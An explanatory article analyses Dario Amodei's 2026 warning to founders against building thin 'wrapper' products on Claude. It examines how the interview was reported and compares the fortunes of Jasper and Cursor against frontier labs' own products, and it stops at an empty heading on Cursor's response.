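# Dario Amodei's warning about AI "wrapper" startups and his advice on building businesses that last

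## What Amodei said, and how it was reported

Dario Amodei is a co-founder and the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. On 24 February 2026, the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath published a long interview with him. Amodei advised people starting companies not to build a mere "wrapper" around Claude, meaning a product that adds little more than instructions and an interface to someone else's model. He argued that nothing stops others from copying such a business. He named biology and financial services as fields that Anthropic had good reason to leave to others. He declined to promise that Anthropic would stay out of its customers' markets, and noted that it had already entered programming.

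Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and five other former colleagues from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance its shareholders' interests with a broader mission (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). Like OpenAI and Google, it is a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable general AI models.

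Amodei came to AI from biology, and he drew on that background in the interview. He studied physics, then earned a doctorate in biophysics. According to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei*, he was so unhappy with the methods for measuring the retina's signals that he co-invented a better sensor. After a postdoc at Stanford's medical school, he worked at Baidu, Google and OpenAI, where by his own account he led research for several years.

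Kamath, who co-founded the stockbroker Zerodha and hosts the podcast series "WTF is" and "People by WTF", recorded the conversation in Bengaluru, his home city. He told Amodei that he speaks mainly to aspiring Indian entrepreneurs. The video runs for 1 hour 8 minutes, according to Flecto's summary page, *The AI Tsunami is Here & Society Isn't Ready* (2026). Wrappers take up a small part of that time, and none of the episode's ten chapter titles mentions startups. The Singju Post (2026) published a full transcript.

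Amodei described the AI industry to Kamath as a stack. Some companies make chips or the equipment for making chips, others train models, and others use the models to build applications, which form the application layer. Companies in this layer usually pay to use a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the model and receive answers. For example, a startup's tool for summarising contracts might send each contract to Claude with some instructions, then show the reply to a lawyer. The startup would pay Anthropic for the use of Claude and charge the lawyer a subscription.

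Anthropic could also bypass the startup and sell the lawyer a finished product, known as a first-party product, which would put it in competition with one of its own API customers. The startup's survival would then depend on its moat, the investors' word for a lasting advantage that stops rivals from copying a business and taking its profits. A moat might be a licence, knowledge that takes years to acquire, or a high switching cost, which is the money, time or risk of moving to a rival product. The contract tool has no moat if a competitor can write the same instructions in an afternoon and the lawyer can change suppliers the same day.

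### The conversation

Kamath and Amodei discussed moats before wrappers. Kamath asked about India's IT services companies, and whether a firm that operates AI for its clients might become obsolete like the man who once worked the steam engine. Amodei agreed that AI agents would automate more and more, but he expected the firms' relationships and their knowledge of how institutions work to become more valuable as software became easier to write. He based this on Amdahl's law, a rule about bottlenecks. Kamath was not fully persuaded, because he could imagine agents handling the relationships too.

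He then asked what an aspiring entrepreneur in India could do in AI. Amodei recommended the application layer. Anthropic releases a new model every two or three months, he said, and each release is a chance to build something that earlier models were too weak to support. He used the same point to argue that access to models will not become a commodity, bought on price because every seller's version is alike. In his view, what the models can do keeps expanding, so the API business never becomes stable enough for that to happen. He told founders to ask what they could make that others could not. As evidence of demand, he said that Anthropic's users and revenue in India had doubled since his last visit in October, about three and a half months before.

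This advice was also a sales pitch, since every founder who follows it becomes an API customer. The release cycle can also hurt founders, which Amodei did not mention in this answer. A new model can make last quarter's product pointless if its value lay in working around a weakness that the new model no longer has. People at OpenAI have since given founders similar advice. According to *Why OpenAI's Mark Manara thinks AI start-ups need new moats* (Agarwal, 2026), Manara, the company's head of startups, told Business Today in August 2026 that the competitive edge was moving from sophisticated prompting and engineering workarounds to speed, execution and distribution.

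Kamath worried that if he built an application on Claude in JP Nagar, a neighbourhood of Bengaluru, and it worked, Anthropic would eventually want the revenue for itself and would improve on the application in ways he never could. He put Anthropic's value at 380 or 400 billion dollars and its revenue at 15 billion, growing very fast. He mentioned friends at Harvey, a legal AI company that had built on OpenAI's models and did not know how easily OpenAI could do the same work. He asked what would stop Anthropic from taking the business when its next model came out in three or six months.

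Amodei began by saying that he would advise basically any business to establish a moat. "You shouldn't just be a wrapper, right?" he said. He described a founder who prompts Claude (gives it written instructions) "a little bit", or builds a little bit of a user interface around it, and said that such a business has no moat. He added that the founder should not worry about Anthropic in particular, because "anyone can eat that revenue", and that the revenue is "not super valuable".

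The words "a little bit" are important here because Amodei was objecting to products that add almost nothing to the model. He had just recommended building on other companies' models, and he is unlikely to have been telling his own customers to stop. Another startup or a rival lab can reproduce a product that adds so little, and a patient user can get most of its benefit by typing the instructions into Claude directly.

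But Kamath had asked about a successful application, whose revenue would be worth taking. For that case, Amodei pointed to industries where a startup could do something that Anthropic would find difficult and did not want to specialise in. Many companies use Anthropic's API for biological discovery, he said, but it would be "really inefficient" for Anthropic to move into that field. Although he is a biologist himself, most people at Anthropic are AI scientists, product people or "go-to-market people", who handle sales and marketing. He said it also made no sense for Anthropic to move into financial services, where a company needs to know a great deal to comply with a huge amount of regulation.

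These are reasons for Anthropic to stay away, but a moat must also keep out other competitors. Amodei had just said that founders should worry about everyone, yet he answered only for Anthropic. Anthropic's shortage of biologists doesn't protect a biotech startup from a drug company, or from another startup with better biologists and the same API. The finance example is stronger because regulation burdens every newcomer, though banks and insurers already employ people to deal with it. Anthropic could also hire biologists, or buy a company that has them, far more easily than it could change financial law. I read his remark on biology as a description of Anthropic's priorities in February 2026.

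The finance example seemed to conflict with something Amodei had said earlier in the same conversation. When Kamath mentioned that he used Claude Code to research stock markets, Amodei told him that Anthropic had an "optimized Claude for financial services". Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, reported for Fortune that Anthropic launched tools for investment banking and human resources on the day the interview came out. Read narrowly, the example is consistent with these products, because selling software to bankers is different from running a regulated financial business. But Amodei did not make that distinction, and a startup that sells research software to banks could not have told from his answer whether Anthropic meant to stay out of its market.

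"We're not going to promise never to build first-party products," Amodei said, and he thought Anthropic should be honest about that. His example was Claude Code, the company's programming tool, which began as an internal tool. Because Anthropic's own staff write code, he believed they had a special insight into how to use AI models for it, and that this had made the company a very strong competitor in coding. He did not think the same would happen in "every possible industry".

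This gives founders a rough rule for guessing where Anthropic will go next, which is wherever its own employees are the users. But a later part of the interview suggests that Anthropic also enters fields where it sees customers struggling, even if its employees don't do the same work. Kamath said he had struggled with Claude Code, and Amodei explained that Anthropic had released Claude Cowork, a version for people who do not program, partly because it had noticed non-technical users having trouble with the command line (the text-only window in which programmers type instructions). Anthropic was therefore already expanding beyond coding when Amodei described coding as an exception. According to Angelo, Cowork came with plug-ins for industries such as sales and finance, and its release earlier in February set off a trillion-dollar sell-off in software shares.

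Amodei had also left this possibility open earlier, when Kamath asked whether Anthropic would eventually need its own email and chat, as Google has. He answered that Anthropic was in many ways a platform company and was happy to connect Claude to other companies' tools. But he said traditional email or spreadsheets might stop making sense, and Anthropic might then divide up products differently.

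After the exchange about moats, Kamath asked which industries still had some runway. Amodei favoured work that involves relating to people, work in the physical world, and parts of the AI supply chain such as semiconductors. He said that code, mathematics and science were becoming more AI-focused. This complicates the earlier reassurance for biology startups, because if models take over more of the scientific reasoning, Anthropic needs fewer biologists to compete. A startup's protection then has to come from something else, perhaps its laboratory or its relations with hospitals.

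Kamath also asked whether someone building an application should choose open source every time to keep the revenue, and he named DeepSeek and GLM5, two Chinese models. The makers of these open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run them without buying access from a frontier lab. Amodei replied that many such models, particularly those from China, were optimised for benchmarks (standard tests) and did much worse on a software test that its makers had kept private. He added that employers know the difference between the best programmer in the world and the 10,000th best matters, and that buyers of models behave in the same way. Within a range, he said, price does not matter much to them, and neither does the format in which a model comes.

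That remark about format explains his low opinion of wrappers better than his answer about moats does. If customers pay for the intelligence and hardly notice the packaging, a company that sells packaging has very little to sell. But the argument also makes things harder for every other startup. If customers accept only the best model, a startup must buy from whichever frontier lab has it, and that lab may also sell a competing product.

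### The coverage

Several outlets gave little attention to Amodei's advice for startups and led with largely unrelated subjects. The Free Press Journal's *‘AI Tsunami’ Is Coming; World Dangerously Underprepared* (2026), a story from the news agency IANS, opened with his comparison of AI to an approaching wave. Angelo led with his unease about how much power a few AI companies had gathered.

Some summaries gave Amodei words or arguments that were not his. NDTV's *What's Anthropic's Plan In India?* quotes him comparing AI to the steam engine and saying that it needed a human to operate it at the beginning. In the transcript, Kamath says those words, to cast doubt on whether the IT companies have a future, so the article presents an objection to Amodei's view as an illustration of it. Flecto's list of takeaways credits Amodei with the argument that closed models leave at least one safety chokepoint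 while open ones create an uncontrollable risk. That argument does not appear in The Singju Post's transcript, where he talked about benchmarks and quality instead.

*AI's 'Tsunami'*, by Mehta, puts "thin wrappers" in quotation marks as Amodei's target, but Amodei does not use the phrase in the transcript. "Thin" is a fair paraphrase of his "a little bit". Mehta's mention of proprietary data sets is a bigger addition, because Amodei never offered data as an example of a moat. The piece appeared on Whalesbook, an Indian stock-alert site with a disclaimer that some content may be AI-generated. One of its headings reads "THE SEAMLESS LINK (Flow Rule)", which looks like a leftover instruction to a text generator.

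Telecom Live's *Here’s what Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says startups should not be doing with Claude* made the most use of the wrapper remark. It gives the opening of an article that Infinity Compliance reposted at greater length. Its quotations differ slightly from The Singju Post's transcript. The reporter has "be just a wrapper" for "just be a wrapper" and "gonna" for "going to", which don't affect the meaning, but the punctuation of the next sentence does. In the transcript, Amodei describes a little prompting or a little interface, then says of both, "That doesn't have a moat." The reporter ran the two sentences together, so Amodei seems to warn only against an interface "that doesn't have a moat", as if some other light interface might have one.

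The reporter's definition of a wrapper is much looser than Amodei's. It includes applications and platforms built on AI infrastructure, which covers nearly the whole application layer that Amodei had just recommended. The article names Perplexity, the AI search company, as a business with a reputation for resembling a wrapper. It also cites an estimate of 90,000 AI startups worldwide from Ascendix, a consulting firm, and media reports that 70 to 80 per cent of them are wrappers. Amodei mentioned neither Perplexity nor these figures. A founder can learn very little from the percentage under so loose a definition, since a company with a laboratory and a decade of clinical data would count as a wrapper if it also sent requests to Claude.

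According to the article, Amodei also "specified" that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI would want to build first-party products, and compete with their own clients, to increase revenue. It was Kamath who made that argument. Amodei may well have had revenue in mind, but he did not say so. He explained Claude Code by saying that his staff wrote code and understood the work, and he refused to rule out other products but did not announce any.

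Telecom Live's most consequential change was to leave out Amodei's remark that founders should not worry about Anthropic in particular. The article opens by warning that startups without moats could lose out to models such as Claude and ChatGPT, and its quotation skips the remark, going straight from the missing moat to "Then, anyone can eat that revenue". The warning is not false, since "anyone" includes Anthropic and OpenAI, and Amodei had an obvious interest in playing down the threat from his own company. But a founder who read only the article would watch the frontier labs and feel safe until one of them released a competing product. On Amodei's account, the same founder could lose the business to another small startup with the same API and a lower price, even if Anthropic never built another product.

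## Jasper: a writing assistant built on another company's model

Jasper is an American company that sells AI software to marketers. In 2022 it was growing fast with a model it rented from OpenAI, and was well ahead of several smaller companies that sold much the same thing. That November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which did most of what Jasper did and cost nothing. Amodei told Kamath that "anyone" could take a wrapper's revenue, but OpenAI, Jasper's own supplier, was the competitor that damaged it most.

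### How a wrapper makes money

Suppose a marketer wants a Facebook advertisement for a running shoe. She opens a writing tool, picks a Facebook template, and types in the shoe's name and a sentence about it. The tool adds her words to instructions that the startup's staff wrote and that she never sees. These might be to write like an advertising copywriter, keep the headline under 40 characters and produce three versions. The tool sends the combined text through the API to the lab's computers, where the model generates a reply. The tool then splits the reply into the three versions and displays each in a box with a copy button.

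The lab bills the startup for the text that goes in and comes out, so every advertisement adds a little to the startup's costs. The marketer usually pays a flat monthly fee, so a heavy user can cost the startup more than she pays. Jasper limited that risk by selling subscriptions for a fixed number of words a month, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies.

The hidden instructions were once worth paying for. Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, explains in a profile of Jasper that people used to need to know how to phrase a request and supply suitable examples to get good results from a general model. Most marketers could do neither. According to Asplund's *AI writing goes enterprise*, Jasper and its rival Copy.ai resold the output of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at a gross margin of 60 per cent, meaning they kept 60 cents of each dollar of revenue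 after the direct costs of providing the service.

Suppose a wrapper has 10,000 subscribers, who each pay $30 a month and use $9 worth of the model. Each month it takes in $300,000 and pays the lab $90,000, which leaves a gross profit of $210,000 to cover expenses such as staff and advertising. If a copycat charges $15 and the wrapper matches that price without losing any subscribers, its revenue halves to $150,000 but its model bill stays the same. Its gross profit falls by 71 per cent, to $60,000. The company would need 35,000 subscribers at $15 to restore its original gross profit.

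Now suppose the lab includes the same feature in its own $20 subscription, which many of these customers already have. They would pay nothing extra for it, and the wrapper can't match that while it spends $9 on each subscriber. If half the subscribers leave and the rest stay at $15, gross profit drops to $30,000.

Bundling by the lab therefore does more damage than copying by rivals. A copycat that buys the same model on similar terms can't charge less than $9 for long without losing money. The lab pays only what it costs to run the model, and it can spread that cost across the whole subscription. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has since described a plan to sell people one main AI subscription, in Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’*. The more such a subscription includes, the harder it is to charge separately for any one feature.

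A wrapper can also lose its customers without anyone launching a rival product. If a new model writes a good advertisement from a one-line request, the stored instructions are no longer worth $30 to anyone who can use that model. Cheaper models don't solve this, and they do little to protect a wrapper from copycats, who pay the lower price too.

Kamath's audience would have a thinner margin. Saloi points out in *Fat vs Thin AI startups* that a model costs the same to run whether the customer is in India or the United States. If an Indian subscriber to the invented wrapper would pay only $10, the startup would have $1 left after the $9 model bill. Saloi used to tell investors that thin wrappers from India could not become big enough for venture capital unless they were world class. He changed his mind when DeepSeek released cheap open-weight models, because Indian startups, which also spend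 less on finding customers, could now undercut American rivals. If the model cost $2, the startup would have $8 left from each Indian subscriber. But another Indian startup could download the same model, so the saving is an advantage only over American companies.

### Growth before ChatGPT

Jasper's founders, Dave Rogenmoser, Chris Hull and John Philip Morgan, had run a marketing agency and sold courses to other agency owners. They then started Proof, whose widget showed website visitors what other people were buying. By late 2020 Proof had stopped growing. Rogenmoser, a trained copywriter, got early access to GPT-3 through a contact at Y Combinator, the startup programme that had backed Proof.

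According to Cromwell's *Hay Bales, Head Starts, and Hard Calls*, he sold the product before it existed. He described an AI copywriting tool at a webinar and asked for $1,000 up front, and 44 people paid. Cromwell was writing for HubSpot, whose investment arm had put money into Jasper, and her account is flattering to the founders. Still, the webinar suggests they had an advantage that a copycat would have struggled to reproduce. They had spent six or seven years building an audience of small businesses that trusted them, and they could sell to that audience right away.

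Jasper went on sale in January 2021 as Conversion.ai, with templates for Facebook and Google ads. It became Jarvis and then, after Marvel's lawyers objected, Jasper. Contrary Research puts its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, at $42.5 million for 2021 and $80 million for 2022. Many of the first customers were freelancers who were not native English speakers, according to Asplund. They used Jasper to write copy and resold it at a mark-up on marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr. Such customers have good reason to switch to a cheaper tool if it writes as well.

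In October 2022, investors put $125 million into Jasper at a valuation of $1.5 billion (Rogenmoser, 2022, *Jasper Announces $125M Series A Funding Round, Bringing Total Valuation to $1.5B*). The company had about 120,000 customers at the time.

Cromwell counts early access to GPT-3 among Jasper's moats, since OpenAI admitted few other companies at first. But OpenAI controlled that access, and the advantage lasted only until it opened GPT-3 to everyone else.

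### After ChatGPT

Rogenmoser and Altman spoke by video after ChatGPT came out. According to Turing Post's *Jasper AI*, which draws on reporting by The Information, Rogenmoser accepted that OpenAI owed Jasper nothing, but said they would have to reconsider their strategies if ChatGPT stayed free. OpenAI soon added a paid version at $20 a month and kept the free one. Asplund puts a Jasper subscription at $50 a month, while Contrary Research says most customers paid $80.

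ChatGPT absorbed work that people had used Jasper for, at a price Jasper could not match. People could ask for an advertisement in ordinary words and correct it in the next message, so they had less need for templates. Copycats multiplied in the same months. Notion, Grammarly, Microsoft Word and Google Docs also added writing tools, so established software companies, as well as OpenAI, were bundling features that competed with Jasper. In November 2023, OpenAI let users make their own versions of ChatGPT. Contrary Research noted that a company could use these to imitate its brand voice, a feature Jasper had by then made central to its product.

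The fall in Jasper's revenue is less certain than the story suggests. Early in 2023 the company expected to reach $140 million in recurring revenue that year and $250 million by the end of 2024. Mascarenhas (2023), in *Sources*, reported for The Information that it had cut the 2023 forecast by more than 30 per cent. The new forecast would then be below $98 million, which could still have been higher than the $80 million of 2022. Asplund says that revenue flattened or declined.

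Later estimates of Jasper's revenue differ widely. GetLatka, a database of software companies, lists $120 million for November 2023 and $88 million for June 2025. *Jasper AI* (Moraru, 2026) reports $55 million for 2024 and projects about $180 million for 2026. It calls the 2024 figure a 54 per cent drop, which implies 2023 revenue of about $120 million, the same as GetLatka's figure. That is well above the company's own reduced forecast, and if it is too high, the fall was much smaller. It is reasonably clear that rapid growth ended in 2023 and that customers left. Contrary Research counted about 100,000 customers in February 2024, a sixth fewer than at the peak.

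In September 2023 Jasper cut the internal value of its common shares by 20 per cent. Commentators applied the same cut to the company's $1.5 billion valuation to get $1.2 billion, but no outside investor had agreed to that price. Jasper has not announced a funding round since 2022, so the $1.5 billion figure that still appears in profiles of the company is four years old.

Jasper responded by focusing on marketing teams at mid-size and large businesses. In July 2023, Rogenmoser told staff that he was cutting jobs to make this shift (*A difficult decision today to set Jasper up for the future*, 2023). In September he handed the CEO role to Timothy Young, a former president of Dropbox, and told Bloomberg that the change would help attract more large customers (*AI Marketing Startup Jasper’s CEO to Be Replaced With Ex-Dropbox President*, 2023). Cromwell presents Rogenmoser's departure as a decision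 made from a position of strength, which is hard to reconcile with the job cuts and the lower forecast.

Jasper also began to combine its own models with those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others, which made it less dependent on any one supplier. It stored each client's style guide and company information and connected to the software marketers already used. Young (2024) gave an example from Jasper's own marketing team in *Ushering in Jasper's next phase of hypergrowth, powered by apps and workflows*. The system took customer records, added information from the target companies' websites, wrote three personalised emails for each of 2,000 accounts, edited thousands of images and sent everything to HubSpot for distribution. One manager ran the whole process. ChatGPT could have written any of those emails in 2024, but a customer would have had to build the rest of the system.

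Young said that enterprise revenue had doubled in a year and that Jasper had more than 850 enterprise customers. By September 2025 the count had passed 900, according to MarTech Series' *Jasper Appoints Chief Revenue Officer and VP of Partnerships*. That is only about 50 more in eleven months, though existing customers may have been spending more. Jasper's announcements give how many times enterprise revenue has grown but not the starting amount, so an outsider can't tell whether the new business has replaced the old one.

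In June 2026 Jasper launched an agent that tracks how brands appear in answers from ChatGPT, Claude and other AI products, and then tries to improve the result. Jasper now earns money from monitoring the chatbots that took its first customers, and marketers who want to compare several labs' products may prefer to buy the comparison from a company that owns none of them. Blake (2026) reported in *Jasper AI Platform Delivers 342% ROI Per Forrester* that in October Jasper expanded a scheme that places its engineers inside customers' marketing teams. This should raise switching costs, since the engineers learn how each customer works, but it also adds salaries that the old template business didn't have to pay. On 3 December Jasper (2026) announced that the research firm Forrester had named it a leader in software for creating and optimising content.

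Jasper has survived for four years after ChatGPT's release, though with a different product and different buyers. In the month before the release, it raised $125 million based on a product that Amodei would have called a wrapper, and that money probably helped a great deal.

### Altman's warning and the case for starting thin

Altman gave founders his own warning in April 2024, on the venture capital podcast 20VC. The episode's transcript, *Sam Altman & Brad Lightcap @ OpenAI*, records him describing two strategies for building on AI. A startup can assume that the models won't improve and build a lot of little things on top of them, or it can assume that they will keep improving at the same pace. He thought 95 per cent of the world should bet on improvement, but many startups had done the opposite. He told those startups that "when we just do our fundamental job, we're going to steamroll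 you".

When Altman said OpenAI would "steamroll" startups, he meant only companies whose products make up for a weakness in today's model. He was describing what happens to them when OpenAI improves the model for everyone, which doesn't require a plan to attack particular startups. The list of takeaways in the podcast's newsletter, 20VC (2024), shortened his remark to "we will steamroll you" without saying who "you" were.

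Jasper's experience suggests that betting on better models is not enough. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a tool built on it could write better advertisements, but so could ChatGPT. Customers compare a product with what they could get from the model directly, so a startup needs each new model to increase its product's advantage, or at least not reduce it. GPT-4 made a single piece of copy less valuable, but it did increase that advantage for some kinds of work, including automated sales campaigns. Asplund argues that its longer memory for text and better reasoning let writing tools take on jobs with many steps, such as researching a sales prospect, drafting a series of emails and sending them to the seller's customer database.

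The best-known reply to Altman came from Olson (2024), a founder who runs Consensus, an AI search tool for scientific papers. In *Sam Altman warned OpenAI will ‘steamroll’ AI startups*, published in Fortune, he argued that most companies start as thin wrappers and that "the only sin is staying a thin wrapper". He was defending his own business. He wrote that a founder's job is to thicken the product over time with better design, new features and services. He called Salesforce a thin interface over an Oracle database and Delta a thin wrapper over Boeing planes.

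The Delta comparison leaves out Jasper's main problem, which was that OpenAI sold a writing tool to Jasper's own customers. Boeing doesn't sell tickets to Delta's passengers. Olson's argument about attention is better. He says Google Scholar is a side project for Google, so a company that works only on scientific search can take more care over it. Amodei reasoned similarly when he said biology would be an inefficient field for Anthropic to enter. This argument holds only while the larger company stays uninterested in the field.

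Olson cites Jasper as a company that the labs steamrolled. When he wrote in August 2024, Jasper had already spent a year doing what he recommends, and its later history supports his argument better than his own examples do. It also shows how little time a founder may get. Jasper launched 22 months before ChatGPT and mostly thickened its wrapper afterwards, when customers were already leaving.

In 华尔街见闻's *a16z合伙人深度访谈* (2026), a Chinese report of a podcast interview, Anish Acharya of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz says founders shouldn't try to plan a moat at all. He thinks models change so fast that nobody can tell in advance where the lasting advantage will lie, so a startup should release products quickly and build up data and customer relationships as people use them. This is compatible with Amodei's advice to establish a moat, since he set no deadline for doing so.

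But use doesn't automatically produce a moat. Jasper had more than 100,000 customers and a record of which templates they used and how they rated the results. Contrary Research listed this data among Jasper's possible moats, but the data didn't keep those customers from leaving. Jasper could use it to improve the writing, but OpenAI was doing that faster. Jasper later added style guides and software connections, which are more useful to a particular client and which a better model doesn't supply.

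### How many startups are wrappers

Telecom Live's claim that 70 to 80 per cent of 90,000 AI startups are wrappers combines two figures. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google VP Predicts Shakeout* had already reported that more than 90,000 AI startups were operating in 2025. That article covers a warning about wrappers from Darren Mowry, a Google vice president who works with startups.

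The percentage probably comes from a 2025 Medium essay by Teja Kusireddy. Mecke recounts in *The Truth About AI Startups* that Kusireddy examined 200 AI startups and judged that 146, or 73 per cent, were selling repackaged ChatGPT or Claude. TBPN Digest's *73% of AI startups are secretly just OpenAI wrappers* (2025) notes that people dispute the technical method. A random sample of 200 would be accurate to within about six percentage points, so sample size is not the main weakness. But the result would apply to all 90,000 companies only if Kusireddy had picked the 200 at random from among them.

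His question also differed from Amodei's. According to TBPN Digest, the 73 per cent were startups that marketed their technology as their own while relying on OpenAI or Anthropic. That may be dishonest and may matter to investors, but a startup could exaggerate its technology and still have a moat.

A similar figure came from India in March 2026. Winsome Marketing's *70% of AI Startups Are Just Wrappers* reports that Prayank Swaroop, a partner at the investment firm Accel, told TechCrunch that about 70 per cent of more than 4,000 applications to a startup programme run by Accel and Google were wrappers. He meant startups that added AI features to existing ways of working without rethinking them. His figure covers only applicants to one programme, many of them presumably very young companies. He spoke three weeks after the interview came out, probably too late to be Telecom Live's source.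 Applying 70 to 80 per cent to 90,000 gives between 63,000 and 72,000 wrappers, but neither Kusireddy nor Swaroop counted nearly that many companies.

To learn how wrappers fare, a founder would need more than a sound count. Someone would have to follow a group of application startups for several years and record their margins, how many customers renewed and how many companies closed. Private companies don't have to publish such figures, and the evidence for 2025 and 2026 is mostly individual companies' announcements and outside estimates. TBPN Digest reports that wrappers charge 75 to 1,000 times what they pay for the API, while Asplund's 60 per cent margin means that Jasper and Copy.ai charged two and a half times their direct costs. Those costs include more than the API, and models have become cheaper since 2022, but the gap is still too wide for a founder to budget around either number.

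## Coding tools: Cursor and Claude Code

Cursor is a code editor, a program for reading and writing code. Four students from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded its maker, Anysphere, in 2022 and released the editor in March 2023. Like Jasper, Cursor ran on models rented from frontier labs. One of those labs, Anthropic, launched a rival, Claude Code, 23 months after Cursor's release. Jasper had almost the same head start over ChatGPT, but Cursor's revenue kept growing after Claude Code launched. In August 2026 SpaceX, which by then owned a frontier lab, bought Anysphere for shares valued at $60 billion.

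### What Cursor sells

Anysphere built Cursor from the published code of Visual Studio Code, a free editor from Microsoft, so developers who switched found the menus and most of the add-ons they already knew. Anysphere added AI that suggests how to finish a line when a developer begins it, and she presses Tab to accept. She can also select a passage of code and describe the change she wants, or hand over a whole task and check the result later.

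Suppose an online shop deducts a discount twice at checkout, and the developer asks Cursor to fix it. Cursor searches the project, which may contain thousands of files, for the ones that deal with discounts. It sends the relevant parts to a model along with her instructions. The model might request another file or propose an edit. Cursor carries out that step, runs the shop's automated tests and sends any error messages back to the model, which tries again. When the tests pass, the developer reviews the changes.

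Programmers call the software that runs this loop a harness, and a model working inside one an agent. A harness is much more than the "little bit of a UI" that Amodei warned about. Without one, a developer could paste a file into ChatGPT, but she would have to know which file, and then copy every edit and error message back and forth. But a competitor could write a harness, and could start from the same free Microsoft code, as the makers of Windsurf, a similar editor, did.

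### What better models made possible

A harness is only as useful as the model inside it. If a model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, it will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only 12 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, that rises to 82 per cent. Real agents can notice and fix some of their errors, so these figures are too low, but they show how a fairly small improvement in a model can make a whole kind of product worth selling. When the sale closed, Cursor (2026) said that better models had taken it from completing the next few lines of code to building "AI teammates" that could do real work.

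This supports Amodei's claim that each release lets founders build something that earlier models were too weak for. Boris Cherny, the Anthropic engineer who created Claude Code, gave a slightly different account in Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*. The interviewer was Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic. Cherny remembers Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, as good for little more than finishing a line of code. That is a little unfair to Cursor, whose users were already asking it to change several files at once. But he also suspected a "product overhang", meaning that the model could already do things nobody had built a product for. He says he suspects the same today.

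If Cherny is right, a founder doesn't have to wait for the next release, because the current model probably has uses that nobody has found. But the founder has to find them before the lab does, and the lab's staff can try each model before it goes on sale. Cherny's example was Anthropic's Cowork, which had usually handled his travel bookings fairly well. One day it worked for a couple of hours and booked eight flights and five hotels, and its only mistake was a room at about $5,000 a night. A travel startup would want to know that agents had become this reliable, but Cherny, who was already building products at Anthropic, was one of the first to notice.

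### How Claude Code began

After joining Anthropic in September 2024, Cherny built a small program to learn how to use its API. He made it run in the terminal (the command line) so he wouldn't have to design an interface. When he asked it what music he was listening to, Claude queried his music player by writing a short script in a language Cherny didn't know. He would not have thought of that approach.

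He gave the program to people who sat near him, and it spread. According to Platformer, 20 per cent of Anthropic's engineers used the first internal version on its first day. Within weeks much of the company used it daily, although it was a bare prototype and many engineers dislike the terminal.

Anthropic released Claude Code as a preview on 24 February 2025, exactly a year before Kamath published his interview, and made it generally available in May. Both Anthropic and Anysphere have reported annualised revenue, which is roughly the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve. The figures below come from the companies, except Cursor's for February 2026, which Bloomberg reported.

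| Date | Cursor | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | over $100 million | not yet released |
| June 2025 | over $500 million | no figure |
| September 2025 | no figure | over $500 million |
| November 2025 | over $1 billion | $1 billion |
| February 2026 | about $2 billion | over $2.5 billion |

Claude Code reached a billion dollars about six months after its general release, while Cursor needed more than two and a half years. The two columns also measure different things, because Cursor paid part of its revenue to the labs whose models it used. Those labs included Anthropic, which therefore earned money from Cursor's growth as well as its own.

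Both products could grow at once because the market was expanding so fast. In mid-2025, Amodei told John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, on the podcast Cheeky Pint that programmers adopt new tools much faster than a bank or an insurer would. He said this was because they like new tools and are close, both socially and technically, to the people who develop AI. Price also helped, because Claude Code was a paid product and its heavy users could spend more on it than a Cursor subscription cost, whereas ChatGPT offered Jasper's customers a free substitute.

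### Why Anthropic entered, and whether the reason generalises

Amodei explained Claude Code by saying that Anthropic's own staff write code. Founders could turn this into a test by asking whether a lab's employees do the work the founders' product is for. Amodei himself treated coding as an exception.

Cherny's account makes the decision look less accidental. He says Anthropic had been unsure whether to sell products, but knew that any product should be related to coding, because that would help the company build better coding models and study safety. Nobody had expected the product to run in a terminal. The staff's enthusiasm therefore helped Anthropic choose a design in a field it already meant to enter.

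This supports Amodei's claim better than the reason he gave. Anthropic would have had a reason to work on coding even if the product had made little money, because a better coding model helps its engineers build the next model. Very few industries offer a lab that kind of benefit; a better tool for reviewing leases, for example, would not.

But Amodei gave Collison other reasons for a platform company to sell first-party products, and those apply in almost any industry. A company that only sells an API doesn't see how people use its models, so it may not know what to improve. Traditional companies can also find it hard to build on an API and may want a finished application, which is at least as true of hospitals and insurers as of software companies. Amodei also called coding an early indicator of what would happen everywhere else, "the same exponential", only faster, which is hard to reconcile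 with treating coding as a special case. On this view, a founder in a slower industry has more time before the lab becomes a competitor, but may be no better protected when it does.

The test also covers much besides programming. A lab's employees answer customers' questions, screen job applicants, review contracts, prepare budgets, follow up sales leads, make slides and book travel. Cherny says new staff at Anthropic are told to ask Claude how to file an expense receipt or when the next company holiday is. A startup that sells an assistant for expenses, recruitment or internal questions should expect Anthropic to understand its product quite well. The human resources tools Anthropic launched on the day of Kamath's interview are what one would expect from the test.

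The investment banking tools from the same launch don't meet the test of daily use, since Anthropic doesn't run an investment bank. But it can get the missing knowledge by hiring bankers or working closely with a few banks. Daily use also doesn't always lead to a product. Anthropic's staff presumably use email all day, yet Amodei told Kamath that the company did not need to build its own email product. The test is a useful warning for founders whose products meet it, but failing to meet it is only weak evidence that a product is safe from competition with Anthropic.

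How much a lab learns from using its own tools also depends on the work. A large share of Anthropic's staff write code, and even the manager, product manager and designer on Cherny's team now do. They can run a program and see within minutes whether it works. Anthropic has far fewer lawyers, and they act for a single client. If Claude misreads a contract clause, the mistake may go unnoticed until there is a dispute. The company could build a decent contract tool for its own legal department and still know little about what a law firm with 500 clients needs.

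The same limit applies within programming. Cherny has said that coding is solved, but he told Newton he meant the kind he does, on fairly new and simple software. The model still makes mistakes on the huge, complicated systems that some of Anthropic's customers have, including NASA. Anthropic's staff don't work on such systems every day, so a startup that specialised in, say, a bank's 30-year-old payment software would know things they don't, despite Anthropic's general strength in coding.

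### Cursor's response

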